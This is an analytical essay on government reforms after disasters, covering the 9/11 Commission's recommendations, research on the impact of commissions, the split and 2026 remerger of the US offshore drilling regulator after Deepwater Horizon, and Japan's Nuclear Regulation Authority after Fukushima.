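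The 2004 act mainly reorganized the government, so its main opponents were officials and committee chairs who stood to lose power. The 2007 act also imposed costs on businesses. It required screening of all cargo on passenger planes within three years, which the Transportation Security Administration achieved for domestic flights in 2010, and scanning of every US-bound shipping container at foreign ports by 2012. The commissioners had not asked for the container scanning, and the Department of Homeland Security has repeatedly postponed its deadline.

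### What happened to three recommendations

Congress did create a national intelligence director, but the first one, John Negroponte, had trouble using the powers the law gave him. The 2004 act allowed him to transfer staff between agencies, but within months Rumsfeld issued a directive requiring the Pentagon's agreement to any transfer that affected its own intelligence agencies. Zegart wrote in 2007 that many officials saw the director's office, which by then had a staff of 1,500, as one more bureaucratic layer. Tama is more positive and credits the office with an important part in getting agencies to share information. The commissioners gave this recommendation a B.

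The commissioners also wanted the government to publish how much it spends on intelligence, both in total and for each agency. The Vindicator's *9/11 Commission members aren't happy with their legacy* reported that nothing had happened by December 2005. In 2007 Congress enacted a weaker version that required only the total and allowed the president to withhold even that from the 2009 fiscal year onward. The government published its first figure under the act, $43.5 billion, in October 2007. The public can learn very little from a total that large about whether any particular agency is spending its money sensibly.

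Congress refused to put the Department of Homeland Security under a single main oversight committee in each chamber. In 2004 the department answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. The House made its homeland security committee permanent in 2005, and the Senate added homeland security to the name of an existing committee, but other committees kept much of their authority over the department. The commissioners gave Congress a B for these steps. Ten years after their report, they found that the number overseeing the department had risen to 92.

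Legally, this was among the simplest of the 41 recommendations, since each chamber can change its own rules without the president's signature. But it required dozens of committee and subcommittee chairs to give up power over a large department. They could block the change, and few voters were likely to punish them for it.

### How it compares with other commissions

Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), studied all 51 American national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He divided them into crisis commissions, which a president or Congress created after a disaster or scandal, and agenda commissions, which they created to promote a policy goal when no disaster or scandal had occurred. He measured impact by checking whether the government had adopted each commission's most prominent recommendations within two years, and by interviewing 209 commissioners,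 staff members and officials, whom he asked to rate a commission's effect on policy from one to five.

The 9/11 Commission had the highest rating, 4.61, against a median of 2.95. Tama also found that crisis commissions had more impact than agenda commissions. In a later memo covering 55 commissions, Tama and Kirchhoff (2019), in *What Makes Commissions Successful*, give these figures:

| Key recommendations | Crisis commissions | Agenda commissions |
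|---|---|---|
| Fully adopted | 56% | 31% |
| Partially adopted | 15% | 17% |
| Not adopted | 29% | 52% |

Commissions created by the executive branch did better than those created by Congress, and commissions with narrow mandates did better than those with broad ones. The 9/11 Commission succeeded even though Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate.

Politicians often create crisis commissions to relieve pressure on themselves. Tama argues that these commissions lead to more reform than commissions whose creators wanted new policy. Bush set up a commission on Iraq's missing weapons in 2004 mainly to defuse an issue that threatened his reelection. When it reported, he told agency heads to explain how they would carry out each of its 74 proposals and had an adviser press them to act. Within about a year, the FBI had a national security branch, which the bureau's director had opposed.

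The difference between 56 and 31 per cent does not measure what commissions themselves achieve, because a government is more likely to change its policies after a disaster with or without a commission. It may then adopt recommendations that match what it was going to do anyway. Tama's case studies are better evidence. Several officials told him that the changes at the FBI and the Justice Department would not have happened without the report on Iraq's weapons.

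The ratings are also less precise than they look. In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Tama's book, Loch Johnson points out that some scores rest on only two interviews and that the median is six. One terrorism commission scored 3.08 even though the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the following year and a half. The commission Johnson had worked on scored only 2.78, though he thought it had quietly achieved much more. Johnson was not a neutral judge, and neither were many of the people Tama interviewed.

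Zegart's results look much worse for commissions. She tracked 340 recommendations for improving American intelligence, from 12 studies published between 1991 and 2001. By the time of the attacks, the government had fully implemented 35 of them (10 per cent), some of which merely called for further study. It had taken no action on 268 (79 per cent). Zegart still thinks presidents and legislators create national security commissions to deflect blame much less often than people believe.

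Zegart and Tama disagree less than it appears from their numbers. The studies Zegart reviewed nearly all date from a period without the kind of crisis that Tama considers most important. She included think-tank reports and the FBI's own strategic plan, and counted every intelligence recommendation, while Tama counted only the prominent ones. Tama counts a recommendation as successful if the government adopts it, because a commission has usually disbanded before anyone carries out its advice, whereas Zegart asks whether the agencies changed. By Tama's standard, a law that creates an intelligence director with little authority can be a success even if the agencies don't change.

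### Were the reforms a good idea?

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, thought Congress should not have adopted the commission's main proposals. In a 2004 review of the report for the New York Times and in his book *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he argued that the commissioners had written an excellent history of the plot but that their recommendations did not follow from it. Surprise attacks are hard to foresee and look obvious afterward, so a successful attack is weak evidence that the intelligence system is badly organized. More central control could make things worse if it led agencies to think alike, because they would be less likely to challenge one another's mistakes.

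Posner also thought that the pressure to be unanimous discouraged the commissioners from airing doubts, and that an election campaign was a bad time to redesign the intelligence agencies. Both the unanimity and the timing helped the bill pass. A commission that took longer, published its disagreements and offered Congress several options might have given better advice, but Congress would probably have been less likely to enact it.

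Zegart found that 84 per cent of the 340 recommendations made before the attacks dealt with four problems: personnel and information sharing, coordination between agencies, setting priorities, and recruiting human sources. Investigators found the same weaknesses after the attacks, so the diagnosis did not depend on hindsight. But a correct diagnosis could still have led to the wrong remedy. Zegart thought the new director had too little power over the agencies, while Posner doubted that central direction was the right remedy. Negroponte's difficulties are compatible with both views, because Congress never gave a director the authority the commissioners had asked for.

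### Two commissions that reported at the wrong time

The Hart-Rudman Commission, led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, reported in early 2001 that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years, and it proposed a new homeland security agency. The commission was prestigious and bipartisan, like the later 9/11 Commission, but no disaster had just happened. The press barely covered the warning, and President Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney declined to be briefed on the recommendations.

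Eight months later, the attacks revived the idea. Lieberman called Hart and Rudman to testify before his Senate committee and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. Bush resisted until June 2002, when, with the bill gaining support and midterm elections approaching, he proposed a larger plan to merge 22 agencies. Congress passed the Homeland Security Act that November. One congressional aide told Tama that without the commission, "the department wouldn't exist."

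That may be too strong, because Congress might have found another way to reorganize border and emergency agencies after the attacks. Still, the same proposal failed before the attacks and succeeded after them, which is good evidence that the crisis mattered more than the quality of the report. A shelved report can also be useful later. By Tama's measure, the proposal would count as adopted because Congress acted within two years, but it very likely would not have counted if the attacks had come in 2004.

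The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported too late to influence the main legislation. Congress created it in May 2009, after the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the bailouts that followed. Democratic leaders appointed six members and Republican leaders four. According to a Just Security comparison of congressional commissions, all six Democratic appointees voted for the final report and all four Republican appointees dissented. In December 2010 the Hoover Institution described the commission as "essentially disintegrating" after a majority of its members refused to meet its statutory deadline.

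The report appeared in January 2011, six months after President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law on financial regulation after the crisis. The commission differed from the 9/11 Commission in too many ways for a comparison to show how much damage its party split did, especially since Congress had asked it to explain the crisis and not to recommend reforms. But its history shows that Congress can pass a major law after a disaster without waiting for a commission, as it had with the PATRIOT Act. Even a unanimous report delivered on the deadline of December 15, 2010, would have come nearly five months after Dodd-Frank became law.

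## The break-up of the US offshore drilling regulator after Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that was drilling it for BP. The explosion killed 11 workers. Engineers took 87 days to cap the well, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. Within a month of the explosion, the Interior Secretary had ordered the break-up of the agency that regulated offshore drilling. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have broken up the agency by law and made oil companies liable for more of the damage from spills, but the Senate did not pass it.

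### The Minerals Management Service

The federal government owns the seabed beyond state waters and regulates what companies do there. From 1982 to 2010, a single Interior Department agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased tracts to oil companies and collected the revenue. It also issued drilling permits, inspected rigs and enforced the safety rules. Delaying a permit for safety reasons could reduce the Treasury's revenue.

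President Barack Obama appointed the seven-member National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. The commission had no subpoena power, so its chief counsel had to persuade the companies to cooperate. In January 2011 it concluded that demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for quick permits had pushed the agency to favor development over safety. This comes close to what political scientists call regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

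The commissioners' best evidence concerned rules that the agency had failed to adopt. Under several administrations, its officials tried to require every company to run a documented safety management system, but gave up when the industry objected. They also proposed making companies report more accidents and close calls, but abandoned the proposal after the White House budget office agreed with the industry that it would cost too much. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among its international peers but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

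However, a regulator with no leasing duties would have faced the same objections from the industry and the same reviewers at the White House. The commissioners also found that the agency was chronically short of money and technical expertise, which separating its functions would not fix. *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), part of a study by the US National Academies, finds no compelling evidence that the agency or its successor acted inappropriately in overseeing the industry. That seems too generous, since the Interior Department's inspector general reported in May 2010 that some inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts from oil companies. But the case that the agency's structure caused its failures is weaker than the commission's report suggests.

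### Splitting the agency by order

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up on May 19, 2010, three days before Obama announced the commission. He did not need Congress's approval. In June the Interior Department renamed the agency the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, and in October it moved revenue collection to a separate office. A year later it split the rest into one bureau for leasing and one for safety.

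| Task | Before the spill | October 2010 | October 2011 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting revenue | Minerals Management Service | Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| Leasing and environmental review | Minerals Management Service | Interim bureau | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Marine Minerals Administration |
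| Safety rules and inspections | Minerals Management Service | Interim bureau | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) | Marine Minerals Administration |

Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, thought the split had made a real difference. He told Northey and Stevenson (*Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, 2026) that a safety official now automatically attended the regular meetings between bureau heads and the department's political leaders. Before the split, safety had mostly come up after an accident.

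The safety bureau's budget also rose by 36 per cent for the 2012 fiscal year, and the number of inspections in the Gulf later rose by about 15 per cent, according to Oil Spill Commission Action's *Assessing Progress* (2013), a report card by the former commissioners. But Congress sets the budget and could have given the old agency the same increase.

Salazar's order gave the bureau no new legal powers. Its inspectors could issue warnings, shut down a piece of equipment or a whole platform, and seek fines under a law that dates from 1953. The bureau was also slow to improve how it used these powers. Nearly six years after the blowout, *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the bureau still investigated accidents under procedures from before the spill, although earlier reviews had identified those procedures as a risk. It also had no criteria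 for deciding when to warn a company and when to fine it.

In February 2012 the bureau announced plans for a regulation to strengthen its investigations and enforcement, but it dropped them in 2013 because it considered other rules more urgent. It also hired a consultant to develop enforcement tools but did not use them. In 2011 it made its regional environmental staff report to headquarters so that regional managers could not sideline them. It reversed that change in 2015, and GAO could not establish why.

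In 2017 the auditors added the restructuring to their list of high-risk government programs. One auditor told a House subcommittee that headquarters distrusted its regional offices, particularly the one for the Gulf, and relied on outside consultants instead, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*. The bureau later carried out the 2016 recommendations. It issued the missing investigation and enforcement procedures in 2017 and 2018, about seven years after its creation.

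### What the commission asked of Congress

The National Commission called Salazar's plan "a significant improvement" but did not think it would protect safety regulation from pressure to produce more oil. ENR's *Oil spill panel seeks industry federal actions* reported that the commission's main request was for an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, completely separate from leasing. A secretary can give two offices different directors, but both still answer to the secretary. Only Congress could have limited the secretary's power to overrule or dismiss the head of the safety agency.

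The commissioners also wanted oil companies to pay fees that would cover the cost of regulating them, and legal protection for offshore workers who report safety problems. They asked Congress to raise the limit on what a company must pay for the damage from a spill. The limit had been $75 million for two decades, while the losses from this spill ran to tens of billions. BP waived the limit and had the money to pay, but a smaller company might have invoked it or gone bankrupt. Interior later raised the limit to about $134 million under a provision that allows adjustments for inflation. A much higher limit would require an act of Congress.

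Before the commission reported, the House voted 209 to 193 for the CLEAR Act, which would have abolished the Minerals Management Service by statute and removed the liability limit for offshore facilities. The vote took place on July 30, 2010, two weeks after BP capped the well. The Senate never voted on the bill, and it expired at the end of the year. By then, Republicans had won control of the House. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil spill panel calls for sweeping changes* (2011) described "anti-regulatory fervor" in the new Congress, where the oil industry's allies wanted to speed up permits for deepwater wells. Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator and the commission's co-chairman, still thought the disaster was serious enough to override ideology.

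He was wrong, and a comparison with the 9/11 Commission suggests some reasons. The 9/11 Commission reported during a close presidential race, whereas Graham's reported two months after an election and six months after the oil had stopped flowing. Most of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 proposals would have taken power from officials, while the oil commission proposed to take money from a large industry. Salazar's order had already broken up the discredited agency, which may also have made a statute seem less urgent, though there is no direct evidence for this. Salazar himself wanted a law, and in 2012 he called Congress's failure to do more "inexcusable", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012).

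Congress did enact one of the commission's priorities. The RESTORE Act of 2012 reserved 80 per cent of the water pollution fines from the spill for restoring the Gulf's ecosystems and economy, but it placed no new safety duties on drillers.

Like the 9/11 Commission's members, the former commissioners kept lobbying and issued grades. *Government and Industry Get So-So Grades on Oil Spill Prevention Efforts* (Schrope, 2012) reported the first set, and gCaptain's *Panel Report Card* (2013) reported the second.

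| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Obama administration | B | B |
| Industry | C+ | B− |
| Congress | D | D+ |

Congress got its slightly better grade for the RESTORE Act. The industry got a low grade in 2012 partly because of three more spills in the preceding year, and a higher one in 2013 partly because there had been no major spills. The new equipment the companies had bought and the stricter standards they had written were better reasons to raise the grade than one year without a major spill.

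Unlike the 9/11 report card, these grades did not help produce a law. In 2013 the graders wrote that neither chamber of Congress had shown any interest in the outstanding issues during the past year.

### Binding rules under existing law

The government imposed new duties on oil companies without new legislation, because the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953, as amended, lets the Interior Department regulate offshore drilling.

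In September 2010, the interim bureau adopted the safety management rule that the industry had resisted for years. It requires each company to identify the hazards of its operations, write procedures for controlling them, train its workers and audit the results. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, had published a voluntary standard for safety management, which many companies had not fully followed. The rule made the standard compulsory. A second rule, in 2013, required independent auditors. The National Academies consider compulsory safety management potentially the most important reform after the spill.

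Ten years after the blowout, audits showed that some companies were using their systems to keep improving, while others remained unevenly committed. A company can produce all the required documents without changing much on the rig. The rule still refers to the third edition of the industry standard, although a fourth came out in 2019. In a list of planned rules, BSEE (2025) proposed adopting the newer edition and covering the cybersecurity of offshore equipment.

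The well control rule took longer. The safety bureau issued it in April 2016, six years after the accident. It deals mainly with the blowout preventer, a large assembly of valves that is supposed to seal a well if oil and gas start to escape. The one at Macondo failed. The rule required more capable blowout preventers, a minimum safety margin during drilling, time limits for testing equipment, and reports whenever a blowout preventer failed. For some operations, companies also had to monitor the well remotely in real time.

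President Donald Trump ordered a review of the rule in 2017. The bureau had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers from it by the time it published a revision in May 2019, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. The revision left most of the rule in place but let companies request exceptions to the drilling margin and the monitoring requirement in some circumstances. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the bureau had disregarded the evidence behind the original rule. Under President Joe Biden, the bureau tightened parts of the rule again in 2023, for example by requiring companies to start investigating a failed blowout preventer within 90 days instead of 120.

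In February 2026, under Trump again, the bureau proposed returning to 120 days and dropping some paperwork. It estimated that this would save the industry $434,412 over ten years (Federal Register, 2026). Three changes of president have altered details of the well control rule without removing its main requirements. This may be partly because each revision has to go through full rulemaking and companies had already bought the equipment.

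Other rules may be less secure. gCaptain's *Trump administration proposes rolling back Obama era Arctic drilling rules* describes a 2026 proposal to revise requirements for relief rigs and containment equipment off Alaska, where a blowout would be particularly hard to stop.

The bureau also had the power to update its rules on oil spill response plans, which date from 1997, and it started work soon after its creation in 2011. According to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, dated November 2026, the proposal to incorporate the lessons of Deepwater Horizon was still stalled inside the Interior Department in May 2026. Neither Congress nor the old agency's mixture of duties caused this delay, since a bureau devoted to safety had been working on the rule for 15 years.

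### Is drilling in the Gulf safer?

By 2013 the former commissioners were confident that offshore drilling was "much safer". But the Chemical Safety Board, which finished its own investigation in April 2016, concluded that the new rules still did too little to make companies reduce the risk of a major accident, and that the regulator lacked the power to check their efforts before something went wrong. In the North Sea, a company must submit a "safety case" that assesses the dangers of a particular operation and explains how the company will control them. The National Commission had recommended a similar system for the United States, to supplement detailed rules about equipment.

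The Gulf has not had another blowout on the scale of Macondo. But assuming one such accident every 25 years on average, there would be a 53 per cent chance of going 16 years without one even if nothing had changed. Smaller accidents continued, including an explosion on a production platform in November 2012 that killed three workers. The safety bureau cited the four companies involved for 40 violations.

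Injury counts are a poor substitute, because the precautions that prevent falls and crushed fingers differ from those that keep a well under control. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

Close calls and equipment failures would be more informative. The safety bureau funds a program, SafeOCS, that collects reports of them. By July 2022, companies responsible for 92 per cent of offshore production were contributing data voluntarily, though they were a small share of the companies working offshore. Individual workers still rarely filed reports. A similar program in aviation receives about 100,000 reports a year, and the people who file them have legal protection if they admit a mistake. Offshore workers lack comparable protection, and the bureau told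 the National Academies that strengthening whistleblower protection would require an act of Congress.

*A Model for Assessing Industry Risk Profile* (National Academies, 2023) divides the risk of a disaster into 15 elements, such as workers, equipment and regulation. The academies' committee decided that it did not have enough data to calculate the risk, so it judged how well the industry managed each element at the time of Macondo and at the time of the report, on a scale from "unacceptable" to "mature". It concluded that companies and regulators had made substantial improvements but that some elements were not yet mature, especially the sharing of data that might warn of a major accident. These findings rest on the committee's judgment, which was informed by three members' decades of experience managing offshore operations. Representatives of the main trade associations declined to meet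 the committee.

The best evidence of improvement may be the equipment for stopping a spill. In April 2010, nobody had a system ready that could cap a blown-out well in deep water. Three years later, companies drilling in the Gulf had access to three such systems, and the industry had tested one successfully. These systems should make a blowout much shorter than 87 days, but they don't make one less likely. The industry paid for the equipment, although the safety bureau pressed companies to prepare better response plans. The companies also set up their own Center for Offshore Safety.

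### Recombining the bureaus in 2026

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists accused the administration of undoing a central reform of 2010. The former commissioners had foreseen this risk and in 2013 asked Congress to write the post-spill structure into law, but Congress did not. Salazar had separated leasing from safety by order, so Burgum could reunite them the same way, whereas Japan would need a new statute to undo its nuclear reorganization.

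In the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argued that the split had created duplicate managers and computer systems, and that reviews had blamed the disaster mainly on the companies, not on how the old agency was organized. The National Commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, but its members also said that the regulator needed fundamental reform. Burgum accepted part of their argument by leaving revenue collection in its own office, citing the need to avoid conflicts of interest. All existing safety rules stayed in force.

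People who know the agencies disagree about how much the merger matters. The commission's lead investigator called it "exceedingly reckless", according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Rep. Jared Huffman's office, 2026). Cruickshank thought a combined agency could still make safety a high priority if its leaders wanted to, though he said a separate bureau had made that easier. James Noe, an offshore industry lobbyist, told Northey and Stevenson that oil companies had not pushed for the change. Some lawmakers appeared unfamiliar with the plan when Interior announced it in April, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (Rep. Jared Huffman's office, 2026).

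Staff cuts may do more harm than the merger. The two bureaus had about 1,500 full-time employees under Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, and the administration has proposed 874. Meanwhile, a 2025 budget law requires more lease sales in the Gulf and off Alaska, and the new agency must also oversee the country's first offshore mining industry. The top safety regulator in Alaska wrote in a public comment that his office's staffing had fallen "below sustainable levels". After the press reported his comment, the administration put him on leave.

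Interior counted about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, so routine inspections had not collapsed. Spill preparedness looks worse. GAO found that the safety bureau had done fewer checks and exercises since 2019, partly because it had fewer staff, and that it had met its target for the most valuable unannounced exercises only once in seven years. Burgum says he wants more inspectors. His order gives the new agency's director until July 2027 to report on what the agency has done to expand and modernize inspections.

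## Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down. Nobody died from direct exposure to radiation, but about 160,000 people had to leave their homes. By March 2020, Fukushima Prefecture had counted 2,301 deaths related to the disaster and the evacuation, according to the *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a review of what Japan had learned by the Japanese think tank Asia Pacific Initiative.

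In September 2012 Japan replaced its two nuclear safety bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Japan's parliament made this change by statute and imposed new duties on power companies at the same time, whereas the US Interior Secretary had broken up his offshore drilling regulator by order.

### The old regulators

Before the accident, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency licensed and inspected reactors. It was part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, in the Cabinet Office, was supposed to double-check the agency's licensing decisions. But both bodies used the same guidelines, so, in the words of the Advisory Committee for Prevention of Nuclear Accident (2011), a government advisory panel, "the same check is only repeated twice". The commission also could not penalize companies for violations it found.

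Neither body could force an existing plant to meet a new standard. When the government substantially revised its earthquake guidelines in 2006, the safety agency asked companies to check their old reactors against the new version. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, had postponed its final report until 2016 when the tsunami struck in 2011.

Parliament set up its own commission of inquiry by law, the first in its constitutional history. In July 2012 the commission called the relationship between regulators and power companies "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'". It found that both sides wanted to avoid shutdowns and lawsuits, so they had repeatedly weakened or postponed rules that might stop a reactor, such as the earthquake guidelines and the rules on severe accidents.

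In *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the conclusion to the ten-year review, Kazuto Suzuki attributes regulatory capture partly to companies knowing far more about their plants than the officials who inspect them. Japanese officials also tended to change jobs every two or three years. As with the American offshore regulator, creating a separate agency would not by itself fix a lack of expertise.

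### How the opposition changed the bill

In August 2011, before any of the main investigations had finished, the cabinet decided to create a new safety agency under the Environment Ministry. The advisory panel acknowledged the opinion that this was "somewhat too early" but supported moving fast because the existing plants needed a regulator that people trusted.

The government proposed an agency that would answer to a minister, arguing that the cabinet needed to be able to command it in an emergency. Two opposition parties, the Liberal Democratic Party and Komeito, proposed an independent commission instead, and the parties agreed on a combined bill. The Liberal Democrats had promoted nuclear power for decades, and they may have thought reactors would never restart without a credible regulator. Parliament passed the bill in June 2012, about two weeks before its own commission of inquiry reported.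 The US Congress had likewise passed the Dodd-Frank Act before its commission on the financial crisis reported.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority has five commissioners, whom the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses of parliament. The chair serves a five-year term, and the law makes dismissal difficult. The commissioners write their own rules, grant licenses and have their own staff. In a nuclear emergency the prime minister can give orders to other agencies and to companies, but cannot overrule the authority's technical judgments. *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (Katsuta and Suzuki, 2017) links that limit to the confusion the prime minister caused by intervening too much in 2011.

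Other provisions are meant to prevent regulatory capture. People who have worked for a nuclear business in the previous three years cannot join the authority, and prospective commissioners must declare any donations from the industry. A "no-return rule" bars staff from moving to a ministry that promotes nuclear power, so they have less reason to please a future employer. The authority also publishes its discussions with companies and streams its review meetings.

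### Reactors had to pass before restarting

Parliament also amended the law on reactors. The amended law required companies to prepare for severe accidents and let the authority apply its latest standards to plants that already had licenses, a power known as backfitting. The authority could order a plant that fell short to stop operating or make changes, and could revoke the license of a company that disobeyed.

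The new standards took effect in July 2013. They require barriers and watertight doors against tsunamis, and companies must check whether geological faults have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. Each plant also needs a second control room at least 100 meters from the main building, in case of a terrorist attack or a plane crash.

These powers had unusual force because the reactors were already off. Japan's nuclear generation had stopped within 14 months of the accident, and a reactor could not return to regular service until it passed the new review. The companies lost money until they satisfied the authority, whereas a company with a running plant can keep earning money while it contests a closure, and the regulator has to justify the loss of electricity. By July 2016 the Japanese companies put the total cost of meeting the standards at about $33 billion, according to a newspaper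 survey that Katsuta and Suzuki cite.

This reorganization should not be called a substitute for legislation, mainly because of the new duties. If parliament had only moved the safety agency to another ministry, power companies could have gone on answering new standards with voluntary checks. The statute also depended on the authority's willingness to enforce it, and the authority has enforced the backfitting rules even against plants that had already passed review. After new research suggested that an ancient volcanic eruption had been larger than expected, it made the operator of the Takahama, Ohi and Mihama plants reassess how they would cope with ash. In 2020, two reactors at Sendai, the first plant to restart, had to shut down because their anti-terrorism facilities were not ready by the deadline.

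### Restarts, closures and the first rejection

Before the accident, Japan's 54 reactors supplied about 30 per cent of its electricity. By September 2026, 15 of them had restarted, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

| Reactors | January 2017 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted for review | 26 | 27 |
| Approved | 10 | At least 18 |
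| Restarted | 5 | 15 |
| Rejected | 0 | 1 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 0 | 2 |

*Applications include reactors under construction. The withdrawals are the two that Chubu Electric announced in September 2026.*

Restarted reactors must still stop for inspections and repairs, so fewer than 15 run at once. The authority counted 11 in operation in September 2026, 20 offline and more than 20 being decommissioned, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026). Companies have permanently closed 21 of the original 54, including all ten at the two Fukushima plants. Many of the other 11 were old or small, and upgrading them would have cost more than they were worth.

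Reviews have taken from 14 months, for the first reactor at Sendai, to 12 years, for the third reactor at Tomari in Hokkaido. Approval does not guarantee a restart. Companies also seek the consent of local governments, although no law requires it, and courts have halted some approved reactors at the request of residents.

The authority did not formally reject any application for more than a decade, until it turned down the second reactor at Tsuruga in November 2024. Its standards prohibit important reactor buildings above an active fault, and the Japan Atomic Power Company could not show that a nearby fault was inactive or that it did not run under the reactor. The review took nine years, partly because the company had rewritten descriptions of its drilling samples without telling the commissioners.

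The Tsuruga decision is good evidence against regulatory capture, since the old regulators and the companies shared an interest in never closing a reactor on safety grounds. The commissioners put the burden of proof on the company and accepted that the reactor might never run again. But they took nine years to refuse the application, which had looked doubtful from the start because a panel of experts had told them in 2013 that the fault under the reactor was probably active.

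The restarted reactors have run for fewer than 150 reactor-years, which is too short to show whether they are safer. In 2013 the authority set a target of less than one large release of radioactive material per million reactor-years. Even if the true rate were one per thousand reactor-years, there would be at least an 86 per cent chance of having seen no such release so far. The barriers, pumps and backup power supplies are better evidence than this operating record that a tsunami like the one in 2011 would do less damage.

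### Pressure from the government

The 2012 act required the government to review the authority's organization within three years. By 2015 Shinzo Abe's government was trying to restart reactors, and critics feared it would use the review to bring the commissioners under closer political control, perhaps by moving them to the Cabinet Office. The government left the authority attached to the Environment Ministry, with its legal independence intact.

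A proposal to extend reactor lifetimes was a more serious test of the authority's independence. The 2012 legislation limited a reactor's operating life to 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20. In 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government wanted to let some reactors run longer by not counting time spent offline for safety reviews or under court orders. That December, a citizens' group revealed that the authority's staff had been discussing the change with industry ministry officials since July, months before the commissioners took it up. The staff said they had only exchanged information. At the time, the authority's three most senior staff had all come from that ministry. The no-return rule allows such hiring because it restricts only where officials can go next.

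In February 2023 the commissioners, who usually decide by consensus, voted four to one to accept the change. Akira Ishiwata, a geologist, voted against it because he saw no new scientific finding behind it and did not think it would make reactors safer. He also pointed out that the longer a strict review took, the older the reactor would be when it stopped running. Another commissioner voted in favor but complained that an outside deadline had rushed them.

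The majority of commissioners argued that how long to use nuclear plants was a question of energy policy, and that their job was to check whether each reactor was still safe. The distinction is reasonable, since a well-maintained reactor does not suddenly become dangerous at 60 years. Parliament passed the change in May 2023. The industry minister now decides on extensions, while the authority must approve a plan for managing a reactor's aging after 30 years and at least every ten years after that. But a fixed limit is harder to lobby against than a technical judgment, and the commissioners gave up the limit on a timetable that suited the government.

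The authority's independence from ministers did not protect it from a change in the law, but the government had to argue for the change in parliament. Ishiwata dissented in public and kept his job until his term ended in 2024.

The parliamentary commission also recommended that parliament appoint a standing group of independent experts to follow up the commission's findings. Both chambers set up special committees on nuclear power, but Asia Pacific Initiative found that neither had the expertise to check the regulator's work.

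### Complaints that the authority is too rigid

Power companies have argued since 2013 that the reviews are slow and overly detailed. In one case, examiners wanted a company to chain down emergency power trucks so they would not topple in an earthquake. Workers would then have to remove the chains before using the trucks, when minutes might matter. Asia Pacific Initiative also found that companies avoided some extra safety improvements because any change could trigger another review.

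The ten-year review describes the authority's approach as "homework" regulation, in which the authority sets a list of requirements, the company completes it, and both may come to believe that a completed list means a safe plant. By 2020, the risk assessments that companies had published still left out an earthquake combined with a tsunami and simultaneous accidents at several reactors, both of which happened at Fukushima. Kazuto Suzuki would prefer the authority to set goals and let companies work out how to meet them. He thinks it has confused independence with isolation. George Apostolakis, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the investigators that the Japanese commissioners were "really killing the industry".

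American regulators must generally show that the benefits of a backfit, a required change to an existing plant, justify its cost, unless the plant needs it for adequate protection. Japan has no comparable test. Such a test would probably have prevented some wasteful demands, but it depends on estimates of how often large earthquakes and tsunamis occur, and experts disagree widely about these. Before 2011, this kind of uncertainty gave TEPCO a reason to delay safety upgrades.

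The authority also has reason to be wary of informal dialogue. Eiji Hiraoka, who was deputy head of the old safety agency during the accident, said that companies still seemed to believe a regulator would give in if they lobbied it enough. The companies have also caused some of the delay themselves, as at Tsuruga. But a 12-year review is hard to defend on safety grounds alone, because Japan burned more coal and gas while reactors stood idle, and air pollution from these fuels also kills people.

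In 2020 the authority introduced a new inspection system, based on the American one, that concentrates on the largest risks and gives companies more responsibility for finding problems.

### Evacuation plans

The authority writes guidelines for nuclear emergencies but does not assess whether people near a plant could evacuate. Local governments draw up the evacuation plans, and a reactor can pass its safety review without a workable one. In the United States, emergency planning is part of licensing. The lack of such a requirement in Japan is probably the largest gap in the reform, since evacuation caused so much of the harm at Fukushima.

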